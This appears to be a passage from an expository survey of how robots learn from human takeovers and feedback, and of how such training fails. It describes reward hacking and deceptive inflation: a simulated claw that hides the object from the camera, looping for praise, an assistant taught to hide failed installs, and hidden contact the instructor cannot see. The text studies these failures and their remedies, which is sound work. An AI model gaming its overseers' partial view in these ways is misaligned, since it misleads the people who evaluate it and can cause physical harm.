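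Human experts supervised a second set of experiments in a two-dimensional driving simulator. Sometimes they didn't react in time, and sometimes they saw the car drifting and waited to see if it would recover. On a simulated highway, the car trained with EIL was the fastest, but every run ended early in a crash or off the road. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to EIL treating steps without an intervention as good, so when experts take over late, many of the steps it reinforces are the beginnings of accidents.

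In their own method, the expert rates how late each takeover was, from 1 (a minor mistake) to 4 (a crash that has happened or that the expert can't prevent). The method then learns a cost function by comparing stretches of driving. A stretch where even a tolerant expert took over must have been worse than one that a stricter expert let pass. On the highway, 34% of runs ended early with this method. The figure rose to 58% when the researchers replaced the experts' own ratings with the level of tolerance they had asked the experts to aim for. The gains over EIL were much smaller at a roundabout (24% against 30%) and an intersection (40% against 44%). Asking people how late they were seems to help, but it provides no information about mistakes where the expert never took over.

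### What prompts a takeover

Instructors also take over for reasons unrelated to danger. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot on three manipulation tasks, for a total of 24 training runs and about 200,000 steps. The quality of the robot's current action barely predicted whether people intervened. Its recent progress was a better predictor, because people tended to take over after a stretch in which the robot had stalled or gone backwards.

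This is a problem when interventions serve as a safety signal. An arm that moves briskly past somebody's fingers is making good progress, while one that waits for the hand to move looks stuck. As an invented example, suppose instructors interrupt the dangerous shortcut 20% of the time and, out of impatience, the safe detour 30% of the time. Under RLIF's reward, the average penalty per attempt is 0.2 for the shortcut and 0.3 for the detour, so training favours the shortcut. However, the eight participants were not watching for injuries, and people might react much faster to a real arm approaching a real hand.

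### Learning from unreliable takeovers

Zhang and colleagues designed GAINS to tolerate inconsistent timing without estimating the delay. The robot earns +10 for completing the task and −1 for a safety violation or for the step just before a takeover. Other steps earn 0 in simulation and −0.05 on real robots, where the small penalty encourages speed.

GAINS predicts the whole distribution of returns for each action, whereas most methods predict only the average. Two networks each output 25 quantiles, which are values that the return falls below with a given probability. Training discards the highest estimates to reduce overestimation. When the robot acts, it samples several candidate actions, averages the lower part of each predicted distribution, and executes the action with the highest average.

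Suppose one action always returns 6, while another returns 9 in 80% of cases and −1 in the rest. The second has the better average, 7, but its worst half averages only 5, so a robot that compares the worst halves chooses the first. The choice depends on the cutoff. The worst 70% of the second action's returns average 6.1, so a robot using that cutoff chooses the second. Zhang and colleagues used the lowest 50% for two of their simulated tasks and the lowest 70% for the other two. Neither setting gives much weight to rare events. If the bad outcome occurred in only 2% of cases, the second action's worst half would average 8.6, well above the first action's 6.

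GAINS reached 94% success at arranging boxes, the task where it most clearly outperformed the other methods, and the trained policy had no safety violations there. When the robot executed an action sampled from its policy without comparing candidate actions by their lower tails, success on that task fell by 13.4% and total safety violations during training rose by 28 on average. When the researchers disturbed the robot in simulation, it recovered and finished the task 80.3% of the time. On two real tasks, picking up a spoon and inserting a USB plug, GAINS passed 90% success within 35 to 60 minutes.

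These results come from three training runs per method. In the simulations, people decided when to intervene, but a trained policy carried out the corrections, so they were far more consistent than human ones. The robot committed a violation if it left the workspace, moved too fast or collided with itself. None of the tests involved a person in the robot's way.

The reward scale can also favor risky movements. Before discounting, a movement that provokes a takeover every time still increases the expected reward if it raises the chance of success by more than ten percentage points. On a real robot, 20 extra steps carry the same penalty as one takeover. The cup-carrying arm needs 30 extra steps to go around the hand, so the detour would carry a penalty of 1.5, compared with 1 for a takeover.

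### Avoiding danger or avoiding the instructor

Under RLIF's reward, the best possible score is 0, and any behaviour that never provokes a takeover earns it. The robot can earn it by going around the hand, but also by brushing the hand on the side the instructor can't see. Zhang and colleagues ran the original RLIF on a simulated cabinet-opening task. For about 3,000 steps it did as well as a version with added rewards for success and penalties for violations, and then it deteriorated quickly. They explain that it "learns primarily to avoid interventions" when nothing guides it toward the goal.

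The peg and cloth results count against a sweeping conclusion. If an attentive operator interrupts every kind of bad behaviour, the robot can avoid interruptions only by doing the task properly. Luo and colleagues also showed in simulation that the timing of takeovers carries information. On a task in which a robot hand turns a pen, policies averaged 78 points when the simulated instructor stepped in after poor actions and 35 when it stepped in at random. Performance fell as the researchers made the instructor's judgement of the robot's actions less accurate. The method's mathematical guarantee also assumes that the instructor usually intervenes when the robot's action is clearly worse than their own. This assumption can fail when a contact is hidden, even if it holds for a misaligned peg.

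Rewarding takeovers creates the opposite problem. Teegavarapu and colleagues add a bonus for the instructor's corrections to encourage the robot to explore in that direction. With a single value network, the bonus would spread back to the steps before the takeover, and the robot would learn to get into trouble that prompts one. They prevent this by training a second network on the task reward alone and using only that network to estimate future returns.

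To find out whether a robot has learned to avoid danger, researchers would have to count every dangerous event, including those the instructor did not react to. GAINS comes closest, because its simulator detects violations automatically. But GAINS also penalises those violations directly, so the fall in violations does not show what the robot learned from the takeovers alone.

### Handing the watching to a classifier

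If people react late or miss things, software could learn to intervene for them. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes an early test of this idea on three Atari games. A person watched a slowed-down game for about four and a half hours and blocked every action that would lead to a "catastrophe", such as moving the paddle in Pong too close to the bottom of the screen. The software replaced each blocked action with a safe one and penalized the learner. A classifier called the Blocker then learned to imitate the person's decisions and permanently replaced them.

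The Blocker prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders. In Road Runner, where the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level, an early version of the Blocker failed. Dying at the right moment let the player repeat the easy level and collect more points. After 16 million frames, the learner learned to wait for its pursuer at the very top of the screen, a position that the Blocker did not classify as dangerous. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in their 20,000 training labels and retrained the Blocker, after which the death rate fell by a factor of 20 but did not reach zero.

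Penalties alone did not work either. Learners that received a large penalty for each catastrophe, but whose actions nobody blocked, never stopped causing them. The researchers found that this happened in Pong because, once the learner had avoided the forbidden zone for long enough, further training made it gradually forget what it had learned about the zone.

Saunders and colleagues estimate the labour with a simple formula:

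$$C=t_{\text{human}}\times\rho\times N_{\text{cat}},$$

where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time a person needs per observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations per catastrophe, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs as examples. For Pong, 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120 comes to a little over four hours. Once the learner had mostly stopped attempting catastrophes, $\rho$ rose to about 100,000. Collecting the same 120 examples from such a learner would take 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms to explore, they estimate at least a year. Gu, Kshirsagar and colleagues (2023), in *A Human-Centered Safe Robot Reinforcement Learning Framework with Interactive Behaviors*, call the labour prohibitive for complex real-world applications. They add that work on safe robot learning often overlooks the possibility that people give wrong safety signals.

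Recent robot systems automate the decision to intervene. *UniIntervene* (2026) trains a module that steps in when progress has stalled for some time. Its successor, *UniIntervene++* (2026), also chooses the correction and decides when to hand back control, and keeps human takeover as a safety backstop. In *TimelyDAgger* (2026), the robot monitors itself and asks an expert to take over, then uses the expert's feedback to adjust when it asks. These designs reduce the work of supervising robots, but a module that looks for stalled progress would not stop an arm that is moving smoothly toward someone's hand, so a human still has to intervene in such cases.

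### Attention over long sessions

A human backstop has to watch a machine that rarely fails and react at once when it does. Psychologists have studied this kind of monitoring since the 1940s, when Norman Mackworth tested radar operators. People detect fewer rare signals as a session goes on, a decline called the vigilance decrement. According to *Underload on the Road*, most of the drop comes in the first 15 minutes, and performance then levels off over the next 30 to 90 minutes. Rare signals and undemanding tasks make the decrement more likely. The review *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques* cites a 15% fall in detection over 30 minutes of monotonous work.

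*Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* describes how operators who become passive supervisors of an automated system grow complacent and lose the ability to predict what it will do. When the system fails, they may struggle to work out why and to choose the right response.

The evidence on driving is mixed. In the simulator study *Mind the road*, time at the wheel had no overall effect on how fast people responded to hazards, but responses slowed slightly during partially automated driving and stayed stable during manual driving. None of these studies tested people who train robots, and an instructor with a hand on the controls may stay more alert than someone watching a screen.

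Even so, an improving robot creates conditions in which people's attention tends to lapse. By Saunders and colleagues' figures, at 0.8 seconds per observation, the person overseeing Pong saw an attempted catastrophe about every two minutes at first, but would have waited about 22 hours for the next one once the learner had improved. *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur* reports that people who monitor for rare events respond more slowly and miss more of them. Zhu and colleagues also expect experts to wait longer before intervening as they come to trust a better policy. Under RLIF's reward, a hazard that a tired instructor misses late in training earns 0, the same as a safe pass.

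## How a robot can exploit the instructor's judgement

Training makes an instructor's mistakes more harmful because a policy repeats whatever earns reward. If the instructor scores a movement too highly, the robot makes that movement more often. This is the start of reward hacking, in which a robot earns high reward through behaviour that the reward was not meant to encourage.

A robot trained on human feedback can exploit the instructor's judgement in three ways. First, it can learn behaviour that looks better to the instructor than it is. Second, it can earn more total praise by going in circles than by finishing the task, even if the praise is reasonable at every step. Third, it can exploit errors in the reward model that stands in for the instructor, even where the instructor would have judged correctly. The robot doesn't need to intend to deceive or have a concept of an instructor, because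 the learning algorithm tries variations and keeps those that score well, whatever the reason for the score.

### The claw in front of the camera

In one project, Christiano and colleagues asked people to choose between short clips. OpenAI's post announcing the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object. It learned to hold its claw between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

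The claw existed only in a simulator. OpenAI's post describes experiments in simulated robotics and Atari games, and *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) also describes the case as a robot hand in simulation. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes the case among 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by learning systems, and adds that people saw the scene from a single viewpoint. Neither OpenAI's post nor *AI Finds A Way* explains how the researchers noticed the trick.

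The trick works because a flat image loses depth. A simple camera places a point at

$$u=f\,\frac{X}{Z},$$

where $X$ is the point's distance to the side, $Z$ is its distance from the camera and $f$ depends on the lens. A claw 8 cm to the side and 80 cm away lands on the same spot as a block 10 cm to the side and 1 m away. The claw looks 25% larger than it would at the block's distance, but a viewer can use that clue only if they know how large it should look.

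The robot began by moving at random, so the claw probably drifted between the camera and the object by chance. A person asked which of two clips looked more like grasping would pick the one with the claw in that position, and the reward model would then assign that position a higher reward. Covering the object is easier than grasping it, because it takes only a roughly correct position rather than fine control of the fingers. Once the claw covers the object, a real grasp looks almost the same on video.

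OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, without changing the learning method. The lines made it easy for people to judge depth and see the gap between the claw and the object, so their choices no longer rewarded the trick.

A single overhead camera would create a similar problem for the cup-carrying arm. From above, an arm that crosses 10 cm over a person's hand looks much like one that scrapes across the knuckles. If the low path is quicker, instructors who prefer quick deliveries will train the arm to take it.

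### Scoring what the instructor believes happened

Lang and colleagues worked out what happens in general when people judge behaviour they can only partly see. Let $G(\tau)$ be the true return of an attempt $\tau$, and $O(\tau)$ what the instructor observes of it. The instructor has a belief $B(\tau'\,|\,O(\tau))$, which is the probability they give to each attempt $\tau'$ that might lie behind those observations. They judge the attempt by its expected return under that belief:

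$$G_{\text{obs}}(\tau)=\sum_{\tau'}B(\tau'\,|\,O(\tau))\,G(\tau').$$

A standard method that learns from comparisons assumes that the people comparing attempts see everything. With unlimited data, it recovers $G_{\text{obs}}$ up to a constant and trains the policy to maximise how good its attempts look to them.

Suppose the arm can take a detour around the hand in full view, which is worth 6. It can also cut behind the hand, where the camera can't see. That shortcut is worth 10 if the arm misses the hand and −10 if it touches it, and the gap is so narrow that the arm always touches. The instructor believes that a contact happens with probability $q$, so the shortcut looks worth

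$$10(1-q)-10q=10-20q .$$

This is more than 6 whenever $q$ is below 0.2. An instructor who thinks one in ten hidden passes touches the hand would value the shortcut at 8, and so would train the arm to hit the hand every time.

Lang and colleagues define the overestimation error as the amount by which an attempt looks better than it is. Here the error is 8 − (−10) = 18. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it has a higher average overestimation error than the truly best policy and also looks better to the instructor. They note that other work includes intention in the definition of deception, but theirs depends only on how the policy affects people's estimates.

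An instructor can also be too suspicious. Suppose the good detour, which is worth 6, passes briefly out of view, and the instructor assigns a probability of 0.2 to a contact there. The instructor then values the detour at only 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 10 = 2.8. A much wider detour that stays in view is worth 4, and the instructor values it correctly. The robot therefore learns the wider detour, giving up 2 points of real value to reassure the instructor. Lang and colleagues use the term *overjustification* for a policy that reduces the instructor's underestimation but achieves a lower true return. Near people, the extra caution may well be worth the lost time.

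Suppose the same events always produce the same observations. The researchers prove that a policy that looks best but is not must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with a policy that is best but does not look it. The theorem does not establish how large the loss is. It also assumes that people choose consistently according to their beliefs, which the researchers consider optimistic.

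Their own tests used a simulated software assistant and a simulated evaluator, so they are not evidence about robots. The assistant installed programs while the evaluator read a log. In one set-up, the assistant could suppress error messages, and an evaluator who was not suspicious enough of a silent log taught it to hide failed installations. In the other, an evaluator who distrusted a silent log taught the assistant to fill it with unwanted details.

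### More views and informed instructors

One remedy is to tell the learning algorithm what the instructor could see. Lang and colleagues tested this on four versions of their software tasks by giving the algorithm the instructor's exact beliefs. Ordinary training found the best policy in none of the four. Training with this information found it in three, though the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck.

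The remaining failure has a counterpart in the cup example. With $q=0.1$, the instructor's choices reveal only that the hidden shortcut looks worth 8:

$$0.9\,v_{\text{miss}}+0.1\,v_{\text{touch}}=8 .$$

The true values, 10 and −10, satisfy this equation, but so do 8 and 8, which would mean that the instructor doesn't mind contact at all. More labels from the same camera cannot settle which pair is right. Designers could make the algorithm assume that a hidden contact is as bad as a visible one, but only if they anticipate the problem. The algorithm also requires a description of what each instructor believes. Lang and colleagues show that small errors in this description do little harm if the feedback leaves no such ambiguity, and they suggest learning the beliefs from data. They also note that people don't form beliefs about every detail of a complex scene.

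A second camera is simpler, and one at the side of the claw scene would plainly show a 20 cm gap. But the policy will then train against both views, and it can still exploit any place hidden from both cameras. Cameras also show force poorly. A light touch and a hard push against a resting hand can look the same for the first few frames, whereas a force sensor would distinguish them. However, the sensor would register nothing when the arm misses the hand by a millimetre.

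Full observation takes more resources than partial observation, and Lang and colleagues mention mixing a few evaluations based on full observation with many based on partial observation. For the cup, researchers could put a dummy hand with a force sensor on the table for a sample of attempts. They would find that every hidden pass touches the hand. An instructor who learned this would raise $q$ to nearly 1 and value the shortcut at about −10 without seeing any more of it. Lang and colleagues also show that an ideal reasoner who knew exactly how the policy behaves could judge it correctly without watching. Real instructors would need new measurements each time the policy changes.

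### Praise that pays for going in circles

A robot can exploit even an instructor who sees everything, because people tend to praise steps in the right direction. A robot that tries to collect as much praise as possible can step back, repeat the step, and be praised again.

Whether this causes trouble depends on what people mean by praise. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues compared two possibilities. People may give rewards as incentives and expect the learner to maximise them, or they may use rewards to signal that an action was right and expect the learner to work out what they want.

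The participants trained virtual dogs on a board of nine tiles. The dog started in the bottom left corner and had to walk up the left side and along the top to a house in the top right corner, staying out of the garden on the other four tiles. After each step, the participant chose a response ranging from a mild shock (−1) to a few treats (+1), with scolding and praise in between. A loop is profitable if the dog can leave a tile and return to it with more reward than punishment.

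In the first experiment, 39 people judged single steps by different dogs. They also said which combinations of rewards and punishments a dog would enjoy overall. According to these answers, 36 of the 39 had created at least one loop that gave the dog a net reward. One six-step loop took the dog three steps along the path and back to the start through the garden, and earned an average of 1.20. Sixteen people belonged to a group that tended to reward any step on the path, even one away from the house. A dog could earn rewards from such a teacher by walking back and forth on the path.

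People might stop doing this once a dog has learned its task, so the researchers had 37 other people train one dog whose scripted behaviour improved over several days. On the last day the dog walked the six-step loop and still earned 0.67 on average. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), an earlier report on the same experiment, found that the dog made a net gain from 24 of the 37 people. In a longer version, after seven days of perfect behaviour, the loop's average value fell to 0.19, which was not significantly different from zero. People still praised the individual steps toward the house, but less than before.

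These numbers matter for robots because reinforcement learning adds up rewards. Suppose an instructor gives the cup-carrying arm +1 for approaching the tray, −0.5 for retreating and +1 for putting the cup down, which ends the attempt. With a discount factor of $\gamma$, an arm that approaches and finishes earns $1+\gamma$. An arm that approaches and retreats for ever earns

$$1-0.5\gamma+\gamma^2-0.5\gamma^3+\dots=\frac{1-0.5\gamma}{1-\gamma^2}.$$

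The table compares a short-sighted learner with one that gives future rewards more weight. The last two rows change one number at a time.

| | $\gamma=0.9$ | $\gamma=0.99$ |
|---|---|---|
| Approach and finish | 1.9 | 1.99 |
| Approach and retreat for ever | 2.89 | 25.4 |
| Retreat penalty that makes finishing better | above 0.71 | above 0.97 |
| Finishing reward that makes finishing better | above 2.1 | above 24.6 |

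At $\gamma=0.9$, raising the retreat penalty from 0.5 to 0.75 is enough, but at 0.99 the penalty has to cancel almost all of the praise for approaching. An instructor with only a +1 button could not give the finishing reward that either learner needs. A time limit does not solve the problem, because the arm can go back and forth until shortly before the end and then put the cup down.

The instructor would see this as dithering, but it is also a safety problem, because every loop takes the arm past the person's hand again. If each pass carries a 1% risk of contact, the risk of at least one contact over 100 passes is 63%.

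Ho and colleagues then had 180 people train six real learning algorithms, each shown as a dog. Two algorithms treated feedback as a signal, and people taught them the whole task. The other four maximised reward and learned to stay on the path, but people could not reliably get them to enter the house because the dogs kept collecting praise outside. Participants did not reduce their praise for these dogs and, if anything, gave slightly more to the two that planned ahead.

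Scores written by programmers can contain the same kind of loop. Dharna and colleagues retell the case of a learner that earned points for hitting targets along the course in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. It circled in a lagoon, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire repeatedly and never finished the race, but scored about 20% more than human players.

### Which systems can fall into a praise loop

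The risk of a robot circling to collect more reward is greatest in systems that add up a person's step-by-step scores as rewards. TAMER is largely protected because it does not add up future scores. RECAP gives a reward of −1 for every step, so circling only lowers the robot's total reward. HIL-SERL gives a reward only when its success classifier judges the task complete, and nothing for progress.

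Reward models trained on comparisons have a related weakness, because they learn only the differences in reward between clips. Adding 0.1 to the reward of every step would fit the instructor's choices between equally long clips just as well, but in a task that ends on completion it would reward the robot for taking longer. Christiano and colleagues shift their learned rewards to average zero. This sets the arbitrary constant, but the instructor's choices give no evidence that zero is the right average for a task that ends.

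One remedy is for the instructor to stop praising progress and reward only completion of the task. Ho and colleagues simulated a teacher who gave a large reward for entering the house from the path and moderate punishments for entering the garden or walking backward. All six algorithms learned the task from this teacher. However, robots may need many more attempts to learn without praise along the way, and the human participants showed little inclination to teach like this.

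The alternative is to change how the learner reads praise. The two successful algorithms asked which target behaviour $\pi^*$ would best explain the feedback so far:

$$P(\pi^*\,|\,\text{history})\propto P(\pi^*)\prod_i P(f_i\,|\,s_i,a_i,\pi^*).$$

Here $f_i$ is the feedback for action $a_i$ in state $s_i$. A second "good" for the same step makes the learner more certain that the step was right, but gives it no reason to repeat the step for a third. The learner still needs an accurate model of how the person teaches. An instructor who praises every step on the path, in either direction, seems to be saying that both directions are correct. The review *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) takes these findings as a reason to build algorithms that infer people's teaching strategies.

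The method in *PARENTING* (Frye and Feige, 2019) avoids summing rewards in a different way. It trains the policy to predict which of two actions a person would prefer, so the robot has no total reward to raise by going in circles. This alone would make the robot short-sighted, because people may not recognise a good first move on its own. The method therefore shows people longer and longer clips as training proceeds, so they can see what the first move leads to.

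Frye and Feige tested this only on small grids, with a program that gave perfect feedback in place of the person. A robot trained this way would still copy a preference based on a misleading picture, so if the instructor prefers the hidden shortcut past the hand, the robot will take it.

### Reward models that learn the wrong feature

A reward model can be faulty even if the instructor judges every clip correctly. A neural network learns whatever separates the good examples from the bad ones, which may not be what the instructor had in mind. Researchers call it causal confusion when the model relies on something that accompanies success without causing it.

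In successful clips of the cup task, for example, the gripper always ends up open above the tray because it has just released the cup. A success classifier could learn to detect only the open gripper above the tray. It would still score well on test clips from the same source, where the cup is always there too. During training, the policy could then learn to earn the reward without bringing the cup. A model that judges safety can fail in the same way. If the arm moved slowly in all the clips that instructors called safe, the model may learn to treat slow movement as safe and reward an arm that presses slowly on someone's fingers.

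*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2023) studied this in simulation. The reward models predicted held-out preferences with very little error, yet policies trained on them did badly. Irrelevant features, noisy preferences and missing information about the state could each make the problem worse.

Large general-purpose reward models can make basic mistakes too. RoboReward is a vision-language model that scores videos of robots against a verbal instruction. The paper on Robometer, a competing model, reports that RoboReward gave full marks to a robot that handled the wrong object, though an independent test would carry more weight. A policy trained on such scores would get no extra reward for picking the right object, so in a kitchen it might bring someone a cup of cleaning fluid instead of a drink.

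### Low test error and high regret

Developers usually check a reward model on examples that they kept out of training. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, examined what a good result on that test guarantees. They measure the outcome by *regret*, which is how far the trained policy falls short of the best possible one:

$$\text{regret}=\max_{\pi}J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi),$$

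where $J$ is the average true return and $\hat\pi$ is the policy that training on the reward model produces.

As a simplified example, suppose the arm makes only one choice, whether to go around the hand or strike it. Going around the hand has a true reward of 0.9 and makes up 99.9% of the test data. Striking it has a true reward of 0 and makes up the other 0.1%. The reward model correctly gives going around 0.9 but gives striking 1.0. Although the model's average error on the test data is only 0.001, a policy that maximises its reward will strike the hand every time. The regret is 0.9, the largest possible in this example.

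A low enough average error would rule this out. To rate the strike at least as highly as the detour, the model has to be wrong by at least 0.9 in total across the two actions. Its average error is smallest when all of that error falls on the strike, which makes up one example in a thousand, giving 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.0009. Any model with a smaller average error ranks the two actions correctly. The safe threshold therefore depends on how often the worst action appears in the data. If strikes make up one example in a million, the threshold drops to 0.0000009.

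The theorem generalises this example. For a given data distribution, a sufficiently low test error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed error a developer accepts, there are realistic data distributions on which a reward model can achieve that error and still produce a policy with high regret. Fluri and colleagues find that similar problems remain when training penalises the policy for straying from a reference policy, a common precaution. These are worst-case results, so they do not mean that a typical reward model will fail.

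The model's ratings can be less reliable for the trained robot than they were in testing, because the test data come from earlier behaviour and training steers the robot towards whatever the model rates most highly. Dharna and colleagues describe a similar case, in which Ha and Schmidhuber trained a player inside a neural network's imitation of the video game Doom. The player found ways of moving that stopped the monsters from ever shooting. These movements worked only in the imitation, because they led to situations that the network had not learned to predict.

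### Fresh labels, hard negatives and outcome checks

The most direct response is to keep labelling what the robot currently does. Christiano and colleagues report that collecting feedback throughout training improved performance and kept the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model. In the example above, strikes would rise from 0.1% of the clips to all of them, and an instructor who saw them would quickly correct the reward model. However, a physical arm would have to strike someone or something before the instructor had those clips to label.

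Asking people to compare every pair of clips is impractical, so Christiano and colleagues train several reward models on different samples of the comparisons and ask people about the pairs on which the models disagree most. In some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random. The method also can't reveal a mistake that all the models share. If every successful clip shows an open gripper above the tray, all the models may learn to reward that position instead of success at the task, and they will then agree with one another.

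Fresh labels do not protect against misleading images. The claw that only appeared to grasp the object was trained with fresh labels, some of which must have favoured the fake grasp.

In Frye and Feige's method, a robot in an unfamiliar situation pauses before acting and offers two candidate actions, and the person picks one or rejects both. The probability of pausing is $p^{f}$, where $f$ counts the earlier questions in similar surroundings. With $p=0.5$, the robot always asks the first time, then asks with probability 0.5 after one question and 0.25 after two. A more cautious setting of $p=0.99$ keeps it asking for much longer. Asking before acting could prevent the first strike if the person recognises the danger from a preview. An arm that issues ten commands a second could ask only about whole movements, such as "reach across the table".

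Developers can also prepare the reward model for tricks by training it on failures that look like successes, labelled as failures. These are called adversarial or hard negatives. For the cup task, they might include an open gripper above an empty tray, a claw held in front of the cup, and a correct delivery of the wrong cup. Such examples force the model to base its reward on the cup itself. These examples cover only the tricks that somebody has thought of or already caught, while the policy's search covers everything the robot can do. Dharna and colleagues therefore advise developers to keep distrusting a new objective even after extensive testing.

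An outcome check measures the result directly instead of relying on the camera image. To test a grasp, the robot could lift its arm while a scale under the object records whether the weight disappears. A robot that only held its claw between the camera and the object would fail this test. A scale under the tray would detect that the robot had left the cup behind, and a tag on the cup would show if it was the wrong one. These checks are hard to exploit, but like a success classifier, they measure only whether the task succeeded. An outcome check for safety has to record contact and distance throughout the movement.

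### What the cases show about physical robots

The claw, the dogs and the software assistant existed only on screens. They show that each kind of exploitation is possible, but not how often it occurs with robots in laboratories or factories. The closest physical example among the systems described so far is the TurtleBot that drove off after MacGlashan and colleagues rewarded it for staying still, but it misinterpreted the reward and gained nothing by doing so.

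Exploits also occur in physical hardware. Dharna and colleagues retell an experiment in which Bird and Layzell (2002) used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit to produce a steady 25 kHz signal. A program scored each circuit on samples lasting 2 milliseconds. One circuit came close to a perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed that its frequency fluctuated rapidly. It was acting as a radio receiver, amplifying signals from nearby computers, and these signals were steady enough over 2 milliseconds to score well. No person gave feedback here, but the measurement, like the camera in the claw case, captured too little to distinguish a real success from a fake one.

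Physical arms are likely to find fewer exploits than simulated robots, partly because they practise far less. OpenAI's simulated robot learned a backflip from about 70 hours of experience, while HIL-SERL's arms mastered most tasks in one to two and a half hours. HIL-SERL also starts from human demonstrations, so the robot begins near the intended behaviour and has less need to find a substitute. This protection weakens as robots practise for longer and share their experience.

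Exploits are also easy to miss, because an attempt that fools the instructor is recorded as a success. Researchers who review only failures and takeovers will not find it. They would have to re-examine a random sample of approved attempts with extra cameras and force sensors.

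## Giving safety its own signal

Suppose the cup-carrying arm can reach the tray by two routes. The fast route is worth 10 points but always touches the person's hand, and the instructor deducts 4 points for every touch they notice. The slow route is worth 8 and touches nobody. An instructor who notices every touch gives the fast route 10 − 4 = 6, so training favours the slow one. If the instructor notices only 30% of touches, the fast route's average score is

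$$10-0.3\times 4=8.8,$$

which beats 8. The robot learns the fast route and touches the hand on every trip.

If the instructor notices 30% of touches, a deduction above 6.7 points would fix this case by making the slow route score higher on average. But the deduction needed depends on the task. If a quick delivery earned 20 points and a slow one still earned 8, the deduction would have to exceed 40. Designers who combine success and danger in one reward, as GAINS does with +10 for success and −1 for a violation, have to choose the relative size of the two in advance, without knowing how many touches the instructor will miss.

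### A limit instead of a deduction

The alternative is to keep danger out of the reward and set a limit on it. The standard mathematical framework for this is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. The constrained version adds a safety cost $c_t$ for each step and a budget $d$, and the task becomes

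$$\max_\pi\; J^r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J^c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t c_t\Big]\le d .$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over many attempts with policy $\pi$. The robot should earn as much reward as it can while its average safety cost stays at or below $d$.

In the cup example, suppose each touch the instructor notices adds 1 to the safety cost, with no discounting. The fast route's safety cost is then the share of touches the instructor notices. The table compares the two approaches.

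| Touches noticed | Fast route's single score (slow route: 8) | Fast route with a budget of 0.2 | Fast route with a budget of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.0, loses | Over budget | Over budget |
| 60% | 7.6, loses | Over budget | Over budget |
| 30% | 8.8, wins | Over budget | Within budget |
| 10% | 9.6, wins | Within budget | Within budget |

If the instructor notices 30% of touches, the fast route fails with a budget of 0.2 but passes with one of 0.5. Unlike the single score, this result does not depend on how many points a quick delivery earns. It still depends on the labels, and if the instructor notices only 10% of touches, the fast route passes with either budget. If one instructor supplies both signals from the same camera view, a touch missing from one will probably be missing from the other.

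### A price that adjusts itself

Most learning algorithms can maximise a number but have no direct way to obey a limit. The usual solution is a Lagrange multiplier, $\eta$, which works as an adjustable price on danger. The policy maximises

$$J^r(\pi)-\eta\,\big(J^c(\pi)-d\big),$$

and after each round of practice the software updates the price:

$$\eta\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\eta+\alpha\,(\text{measured cost}-d)\big),$$

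where $\alpha$ is the step size. If the robot was over budget, danger becomes more expensive. If it was under budget, danger becomes cheaper, though the price never falls below zero.

Suppose the budget is 0.2 noticed touches per trip, the step size is 1, the penalty per noticed touch starts at 0, and the instructor still notices 30% of touches. The robot begins with the fast route, and each round raises the penalty by 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. After 67 rounds the penalty is 6.7, the fast route is worth slightly less than 8, and the robot switches to the slow one. The slow round has no touches, so the penalty drops by 0.2 and the robot returns to the fast route for two rounds before the pattern repeats. The average number of noticed touches per trip meets the budget of 0.2, but the arm touches the hand on two trips out of three.

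More generally, if the instructor notices a share $q$ of touches, a budget of $d$ permits real touches on a share $d/q$ of trips, or on every trip if $d$ is at least $q$. A budget of zero would stop the alternation, because the penalty for touches would rise until the robot took the slow route and then stay at that level.

Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* that in some constrained problems every optimal policy chooses at random between actions, whereas a problem with a single reward always has an optimal policy that does not randomise. In the cup example, the best mixture within the budget is two fast trips for each slow one. A fixed penalty makes this mixture optimal only at 6.67 points per noticed touch, where the two routes tie. At that penalty, taking the fast route every time scores just as well, even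 though it breaks the budget.

Lindner and colleagues also prove that two tasks with the same safety limit may have no single penalty that suits both. The required penalty is 6.67 when a quick delivery is worth 10 and 40 when it is worth 20. If the penalty is adjustable, the designer can keep the same limit and let training find the right penalty for each task.

### Learning the cost from safe and unsafe labels

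Somebody still has to provide the safety cost. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, learn it from labels. An evaluator watches an attempt, which the software has divided into segments, and labels a segment unsafe if anything unsafe happens at any point in it. The chance that a segment is safe is therefore the product of the chances for its steps:

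$$p(\text{segment safe})=\prod_t p(\text{safe}\,|\,s_t,a_t).$$

This product causes trouble in long segments. If every step is 99% likely to be safe, a segment of 500 steps has a probability below 1%, and training becomes unstable. Chirra and colleagues instead give each step the label of its whole segment and train an ordinary classifier on the steps. With enough data, its estimate approaches

$$p(\text{safe}\,|\,s,a)=\frac{n_{\text{safe}}}{n_{\text{safe}}+n_{\text{unsafe}}},$$

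where the two counts show how often the step appeared in segments with each label. A step gets a cost of 1 if this estimate is below one half, and 0 otherwise.

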